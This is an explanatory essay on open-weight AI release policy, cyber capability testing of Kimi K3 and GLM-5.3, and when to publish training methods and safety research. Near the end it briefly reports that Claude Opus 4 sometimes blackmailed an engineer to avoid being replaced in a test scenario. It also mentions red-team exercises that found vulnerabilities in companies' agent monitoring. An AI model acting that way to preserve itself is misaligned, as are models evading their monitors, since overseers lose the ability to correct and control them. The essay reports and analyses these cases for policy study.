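UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together while only Moonshot had the weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29.

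In one of its ten attempts, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack. An average can obscure how much one success matters to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the true rate precisely, and in a real company the failed attempts might alert someone. But when the attacker runs the model privately, no developer can notice the failures and close the account.

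Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, but the model did not clearly close the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate than CAISI's, from the research group Epoch AI.

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
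| CAISI, combined hacking scale | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI's later assessment, as Vonk reports it | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Releasing a model can add dangerous ability even if the model is well behind the best, because it only has to be ahead of everything else that attackers can download.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a hard case because its developer warned of the danger, took precautions and then released the weights. Z.ai launched the model on its own servers on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings. The company acknowledged that it would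 have no control over what people did with the weights once they were released, and it published them after eleven days.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights. The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to look for flaws and fix them, but it could not make the refusals permanent.

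Z.ai was more open about its tests than about its training. Its model card gives the number of tasks, the settings and the software used in the tests, and noze praised this because others can repeat or dispute the measurements. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the new training data as undisclosed.

On 29 September, five weeks after the weights came out, Anthropic published the analysis by Fasano and colleagues. Vonk summarizes its main results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day,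 with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased malicious people's ability to hack, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Their analysis drew several replies.

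Some critics pointed to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, in which the model looks much further behind. It scored 61% on ExploitBench, while the best American model scored 100%. As Vonk explains, CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best American result. GLM-5.3 could therefore nearly match Mythos Preview and still be months behind the newest closed models.

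Vonk also notes that Anthropic sells access to closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, which is a good reason to look at other tests. CAISI, which sells nothing, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular asked the model to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

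In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had deliberately put into open-source programs. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the correct code can easily spot a change, so such tests may exaggerate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so this problem casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the gap between open and closed models. Memorization also cannot explain how the model found the unknown browser flaws.

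Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its release. Blanco (2026) presents this in *GLM-5.3* as a point against banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but six weeks is a short time, and victims rarely know which model an attacker used, especially when the attacker ran it privately. Criminals may also be held back for now by a lack of skill. In June an expert told Axios that much of the AI-made malware found in real use was poor, and that few criminals knew how to use AI on a large scale.

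*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also cites Kimi K3's failure to reach the most serious stage on ExploitBench as a reason for calm. That is much less reassuring given Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, which was released within weeks after Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of attempts and Kimi K3 built none, although different testers ran the two experiments. Z.ai also ran both models under the same conditions on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks with the longer of two time limits, and Kimi K3 completed 70. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers a considerably better tool than they could download before. How much harm they have done with it is still unknown.

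### Attackers and defenders

Hacking tools help both attackers and defenders, but defenders have some advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws, and once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Z.ai made this argument for GLM-5.3, which it called an "open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

The best example of open models helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July breach, which used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Safeguards on closed American models had blocked a victim's requests, because requests to analyse an attack look much like requests to carry one out. *When guardrails go wrong* cites the incident as clear evidence that open models make defence easier.

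The incident shows that defenders need access to capable models, but developers can provide it without releasing the weights. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Releasing weights to everyone at once gives defenders no such head start. But restricted access requires the developer to choose the defenders in advance, and nobody had chosen Hugging Face's incident team.

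How quickly systems can be repaired probably matters most. A browser company can send a fix to its users within days, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models away from attackers may take money and attention from fixing such systems. Those fixes are worth making under any release policy. AISI treats the gap of 4 to 7 months as the time defenders have to prepare, which is short for an organisation that replaces its equipment every ten years.

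Biology may favour attackers more heavily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result concerns the model's safeguards and does not show how much the model would help an attacker.

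### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, many companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, joined Microsoft in publishing its open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). At the time, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied within days in a statement from Anthropic and agreed with more of the letter than many people had expected.

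| What the signatories argue | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Open weights give start-ups, universities and public bodies affordable access to AI | Agrees |
| They increase competition | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| They give customers control and keep them from depending on one supplier | Agrees |
| They let more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
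| Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more |
| A few closed models would concentrate power and create single points of failure | Does not answer directly |
| Legal measures against improper distillation should be narrowly targeted | Agrees |
| Governments should avoid premature restrictions | Opposes a ban, but wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

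Both sides accept that open weights offer lower prices, more privacy and a way to do safety research that requires looking inside a model, and there is good evidence for these benefits. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's own staff use open weights for safety research. Attackers also benefit from the low prices and privacy.

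The signatories support their claim about safety by comparing weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly convincing. Outside testing does improve when testers have the weights, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows, but the problems they find can be harder to fix than mistakes in source code. Programmers can usually see what to change in the code, and can send the correction to everyone who uses the program. When researchers find a dangerous behaviour in a model, they may not know which weights cause it, and people who want that behaviour will keep the old copy.

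The argument about power is harder for Anthropic to answer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers it the clearest reason for open models, according to Newsroom America's report on the GLM-5.3 dispute (2026). If only three or four companies have capable models, they can raise prices, refuse customers or give in to government pressure, and their customers can do little about it. A marginal-risk calculation that counts only attacks leaves out this harm, which withholding weights could cause.

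Amodei most fears a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the strongest models and uses them for military dominance or repression. Amodei argues that this danger does not depend on whether anyone releases the weights, because the worst such model might be one trained in secret for an army. Amodei therefore puts more emphasis on restricting chip sales. Amodei ranks misuse of open-weight models second and thinks that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

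Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. The signatories also don't all see the risk in the same way. Less than four weeks after OpenAI signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The signatories concede in the letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

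The signatories and Amodei still disagree about who should have to produce evidence, and when. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights once harm has occurred. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that government testers can produce at least preliminary results in a week. Those results did not cover biology or establish what people might add to the model later.

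### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

Refusal training teaches a model not to use a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in the weights. A developer could instead try to produce weights that lack the ability. If this worked, the developer could release the model without relying on safeguards that people can remove.

The simplest technique is data filtering. Suppose Heron's developers are worried about biological weapons. Before pre-training, they scan their documents with a program that flags text about making viruses more dangerous, and they delete what it flags. Someone who later removes Heron's refusals will get little information from it on this subject. To add that information back, that person has to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than removing a refusal. An attacker who has the right documents can still misuse the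 model by including them in a request and asking it to explain them.

Filtering training data is most promising for a narrow subject that few users need. Hacking is much harder to filter out, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card, hacking ability developed faster than the company expected during post-training. Filtering the pre-training data would not have been enough to prevent this. Z.ai could have left out the exercises that deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but it is unclear how much of the ability would have come from ordinary programming practice anyway.

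Moonshot attempted the same thing when it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. To find out how well this worked, testers would need to compare the model with Kimi K3 on the same tasks, then measure how much training it takes to restore the hacking ability.

Filtering also removes the ability for everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. Modular training is meant to avoid this by collecting knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can later detach. Heron's developers could then publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a server. In the release profile, "weights" would become two components with different rules. Amodei mentions recent research on modular training by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight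 models safer, but he doesn't present it as a solution.

But knowledge does not divide neatly into subjects, so the rest of the model may learn much of the same biology from ordinary textbooks, or learn enough to relearn the missing part quickly. Developers can check by giving testers the public version and measuring how much data and computing power they need to restore the ability. If the public version relearns the subject much faster than a model trained without the filtered documents, some of the knowledge was still in the published weights.

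## Whether to publish training methods

Heron's developers must decide how much to disclose about its training, whether or not they release its weights. They could publish the whole method and keep the weights on their own servers, or publish the weights and explain almost nothing about how they trained the model.

### How a method differs from weights

Weights are a very large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but a method is spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism used in most language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation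 at a party. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so it is harder to leak.

A company can cancel a former employee's password, but the employee still brings to their next job the knowledge of which ideas worked and which experiments failed.

Someone who steals weights can use them immediately, but a stolen method is worth most to those with a lot of computing power, who can reuse it for every model they train. Suppose Heron's developers find a way to reach the same performance with 30% less computing power. A rival planning a $500 million training run would save $150 million, while a university group with $100,000 to spend would save $30,000.

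Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception, because many of them are cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or individuals could use them to strengthen downloaded models. As those models become more capable, published post-training methods become more useful to people without a data centre.

A developer has a good case for keeping a training method secret only if several conditions hold. The method must give the developer a real advantage or make something dangerous easier to do. Other people must be unlikely to find it soon on their own, and the developer must be able to keep it secret. What secrecy protects must also be worth more than the outside scrutiny and shared progress it prevents.

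### How much a method is worth

Better methods have contributed a great deal to progress in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that missed a year of new methods would need about 2.8 times as much computing power to keep up (2^(12/8)). But the estimate averages over many ideas, so it is a poor guide to the value of any single secret.

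Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the openly developed OLMo family, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the data. But on a competition mathematics test, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while every other model in the comparison scored above 91%.

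These gains explain why a company might want to keep a method from competitors, but they don't mean that publishing it would be dangerous. A technique that makes models cheaper to train helps both hospitals and criminals. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when such general improvements spread. The safety case for secrecy is clearer when a technique specifically makes it easier to build a weapon.

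### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing research increases or reduces misuse. The effect depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but would not have discovered it.

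Whom publication helps depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from a description, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A developer that makes a single decision about whether to publish all its research will miss these differences.

Defenders also have to be able to use the knowledge, and there has to be a good defence that can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and give up the convenience of a master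 key.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would be more like the problem with locks. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. A program that detects artificial speech might be impractical if it has to listen to everyone's calls. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

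That conclusion is less convincing for hacking, where defenders can use the same methods to find and repair flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the benefits of publication that are unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a method could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### Independent rediscovery

Keeping a training method secret is less useful if other people will soon discover it. There is little evidence on how soon this happens, and some of the best-known examples instead show how quickly people can apply a published method. In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. OpenAI had already described how the model worked, so the students did not have to come up with the idea themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish applying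 a method from coming up with it, and suggest that very few people outside AI research may be capable of coming up with it.

OpenAI's o1 is a better example. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, but did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with comparable performance and a detailed report on its recipe. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a post from the following week, calls OpenAI's recipe a well-kept secret until R1's release. Despite that secrecy, at least one well-equipped rival had caught up only about four months after the preview.

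OpenAI's full lead was probably longer, because its researchers must have had the method for some time before they released a product. The release also showed rivals that the approach was worth trying, since anyone who used o1 could see that long reasoning improved the answers. Because OpenAI never published its training method, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found the same one or a different one that works about as well.

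How long a method stays exclusive depends heavily on the number of rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival has a 5% chance of finding Heron's method in any month, independently of the others. With one rival, the chance that the method is still exclusive after a year is 0.95¹², or 54%. With five rivals it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the odds are better than even that at least one of them finds it within three months. A rival who finds the method may also keep it secret, so several companies can know it without anyone else finding out.

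Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because every group can use it, and the field then publishes work that everyone would have preferred to withhold. They think researchers should choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. The same problem arises when each developer calculates the marginal risk of releasing its own weights. The problem matters less to a company that is only protecting its profits, because it loses its lead once competitors have the method, whatever rule the field adopts.

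### The cost of keeping a method secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal or leak a method. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weight theft and added six that matter especially for knowledge:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside the company
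- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The experts they consulted judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including stolen passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

The study describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker | What changes for researchers |
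|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Very little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with up to $10 million and state support | Isolated networks, restrictions on travel and remote work, company review of publications |
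| 5 | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion and several years | No remote work, government-style vetting, possibly living on site |

The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's recipe responds to different mixtures of data. In a company without compartments, the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Dr Chen's manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a monitored channel between two groups with code names. At level 5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary on a storage device between isolated buildings.

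All this slows research, because progress often depends on someone combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, and most of the others worked in security, so the study is better evidence about how methods leak than about how much discovery a company would lose by preventing leaks. The levels rest largely on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by having attackers of each kind try to break in.

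A company can probably protect a long, complicated recipe from ordinary competitors for a while without great disruption. Protecting a one-sentence idea from a determined government is much harder, and could require the company to work more like a weapons laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not advise companies on which methods to protect, but they say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, which treats openness about each as a separate choice.

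### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and main training method but kept the training data secret, so it is possible to see how far outsiders can get with a method alone. The central technique in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is simple enough to explain in a paragraph. The model answers the same question 16 times, and a program checks each final answer. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

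*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

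This technique works without human-written examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek applied it to an existing base model, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, tended to mix languages, and its output was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of more readable examples, further fine-tuning and a second round of trial and error that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

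DeepSeek disclosed R1's training method gradually. In May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still listed the settings for the main training stages among the missing details. *Nature* published DeepSeek's revised paper in September after peer review, and this version gives many of those settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that it also gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, which was $294,000 in addition to about $6 million for the base model. These figures leave out much of the cost of developing the method. The base model figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Developers who follow the published method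 don't have to pay for the experiments that failed.

#### What outsiders reproduced

Hugging Face began rebuilding the missing parts almost immediately. According to its project page, *Open R1*, it released the first training code on 2 February 2025 and a set of 220,000 worked mathematics solutions on 10 February. By 26 May it had a model that roughly matched one of the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

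| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

Outsiders took about four months to copy one of the small models well, but they had more than the published method to work with. Hugging Face trained its model on reasoning that R1 had generated, which was easy to collect because DeepSeek had released R1's weights. Copying the small models was only the first of three steps in the project's plan. The other two were to repeat the trial-and-error training that produced R1-Zero, and then to take a base model through all the stages. The project's page marks neither as complete.

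Other groups repeated the trial-and-error training on smaller models. The largest that Zhang and colleagues list had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's base model. None of the projects in their survey repeated the full training process at full size. The technique therefore works outside DeepSeek, but the survey cannot show whether the published description is enough to rebuild R1.

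The missing data was less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least for mathematics. DeepSeek had trained its small models on 800,000 examples that it never published. Light-R1 used fewer than 80,000 and scored 73.0% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen examples. Both projects had a head start because they began with a version of the model that already followed instructions. They also concentrated on mathematics, while a quarter of DeepSeek's examples covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks.

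#### What outsiders could not check

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from those models, though the base model would have picked up some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, found this account plausible because the replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe could probably work without such copying. He could not be completely sure, however, and only the training data could show whether copying had happened.

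Test scores are also hard to check without access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that several of the public datasets made for replications contained questions from MATH-500, which may have inflated scores on that test. Researchers could find the overlap by searching those datasets, but they cannot search DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher's response to the *Nature* article, proposes compulsory, structured documentation of training data.

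Even so, publication brought R1 more scrutiny than most leading models get. In response to reviewers, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used and added information on safety. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek had disclosed its methods, which lets other people verify and improve the algorithms. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that almost all work in 2025 on this kind of training for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

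Whether that last effect is good depends on whether faster progress is welcome. A university group that could never have paid for DeepSeek's experiments gained a great deal, but so did every large company with more chips than DeepSeek. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly to control might see that as a drawback of publication.

### How much companies still publish

Few of the companies with the strongest models now publish as much as DeepSeek did. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that they did not disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of the systems that took the most resources to train, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can still estimate the computing used in training.

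Smaller firms don't publish much research either. A July 2026 preprint co-written by Stanford researcher John Ioannidis examined private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and together they accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025, according to a report in *Science* quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. Ioannidis called this lack of documentation a "very weird paradox" for a field that is supposed to be reshaping science.

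The figures are striking but need careful interpretation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have no new training method to publish. A count of papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a report like DeepSeek's. The share for private companies excludes Google, which has long published a great deal of AI research, because its parent company is publicly listed.

Google has become more cautious, too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

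It is often hard to tell whether a company keeps a method secret for profit or for safety. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models for leaving the details of GPT-4's training out of its report. What a company withholds offers some evidence of its motive. A model's training time would be of little use to a criminal but could help a competitor plan its next run. A six-month embargo also makes more sense for protecting a lead than for safety, since a dangerous technique is just as dangerous six months later unless defenders have used the time to prepare. Methods for making models safer are a useful test of motive, because a company worried mainly about misuse would usually want its rivals to have them.

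## Publishing safety research and evidence of risk

People who want companies to keep their training methods secret usually want them to publish safety research and withhold capability research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Under this rule, Heron's developers would publish a better way to detect when a model is lying, but not a way to train the next model at half the cost.

The rule works only if people can tell the two kinds of work apart, other developers use what a company publishes, and publishing it does not help attackers or speed up dangerous development. Each assumption has hard cases.

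### Telling safety work from capability work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This lets developers train a model towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. When OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original model, which had 175 billion. The technique then helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and the revenue funded larger models.

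Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the technique had only a modest effect on the overall pace of AI, since simpler techniques such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Even if he is right, nobody could have neatly classified the original research as either safety or capabilities work.

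Supervising models on tasks too difficult for people to check raises the same problem. If Heron's developers learn to grade long mathematical proofs reliably, they can use the grades both to catch the model's mistakes and as rewards to train it to be much better at mathematics. Whether such work counts as safety or capability research depends on how someone uses it, so a company has a good deal of discretion and can withhold an awkward safety result by calling it "capability work".

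### Whether other developers use it

Publishing a safety technique helps only if someone else adopts it. Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, often talks to company staff who study rivals' papers and safety reports to see how those companies handle practical problems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But these documents generally leave out the details a rival would need to copy the work on its own systems.

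Companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents are one example. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood on and before 21 July. The flaws may have been quite different, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the earlier report, but its monitoring was still vulnerable four months after METR published its findings on Anthropic's.

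Companies also have weak commercial reasons to adopt some safety techniques. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their accounts, but they have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, because each customer bears only a tiny share of the harm.

### Divided publication in biology

Some safety findings would help attackers. Companies that make custom DNA use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) showed that this software could miss some harmful proteins redesigned with AI. The companies needed to know this, but the same information would help anyone trying to evade their screening.

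The researchers worked with the software's makers on improvements before publishing anything. Their public article explains the weakness in general terms and reports how much the improvements helped. They placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. Biosecurity experts review the request. The material is divided into several tiers by how hazardous it is, so approval for a summary does not include the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft, which employs some of the researchers who produced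 the material, gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement.

This divides a single finding into parts with different rules, much as modular training would divide a model's weights. It suits this case well because the makers of screening software, who most needed the details, were few and easy to identify. Attackers can still learn from the article that a weakness existed, and even that could help people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can apply an idea but would not have thought of it. Fixing the software first made the hint less useful. The main drawback is that sceptical scientists have to satisfy a committee before they can check the results in full.

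### Why companies hold safety work back

A company may withhold safety research to protect the public. Readers could use a paper on how users get around Heron's refusals to do the same until the developers fixed the problem, and perhaps afterwards if they had an older copy of the weights. A company may also reasonably withhold techniques that make models stronger as well as safer.

A company may also withhold safety research for less admirable reasons, such as wanting customers to think its model is the only safe one or fearing that an alarming result will attract regulators. There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

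A developer that publishes evidence of risk in its own models can attract bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Much of the press treated this as a defect peculiar to Claude, although Anthropic soon found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A competitor that had never run the test had nothing to report and so avoided such headlines.

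Compulsory disclosure could give companies more reason not to look for risks. METR acknowledged that disclosure may have this effect in a 2025 note on what companies should share, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. METR suggested sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would spare a company some bad publicity, but the recipients could still question it about the risks.

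Much safety research probably stays inside companies for more mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many results seem too minor to justify the time. Outsiders can't tell whether a result went unpublished because the researchers were busy, cautious or embarrassed.

### What the transparency scores measure

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much companies disclose. In its latest scores, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100.

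| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
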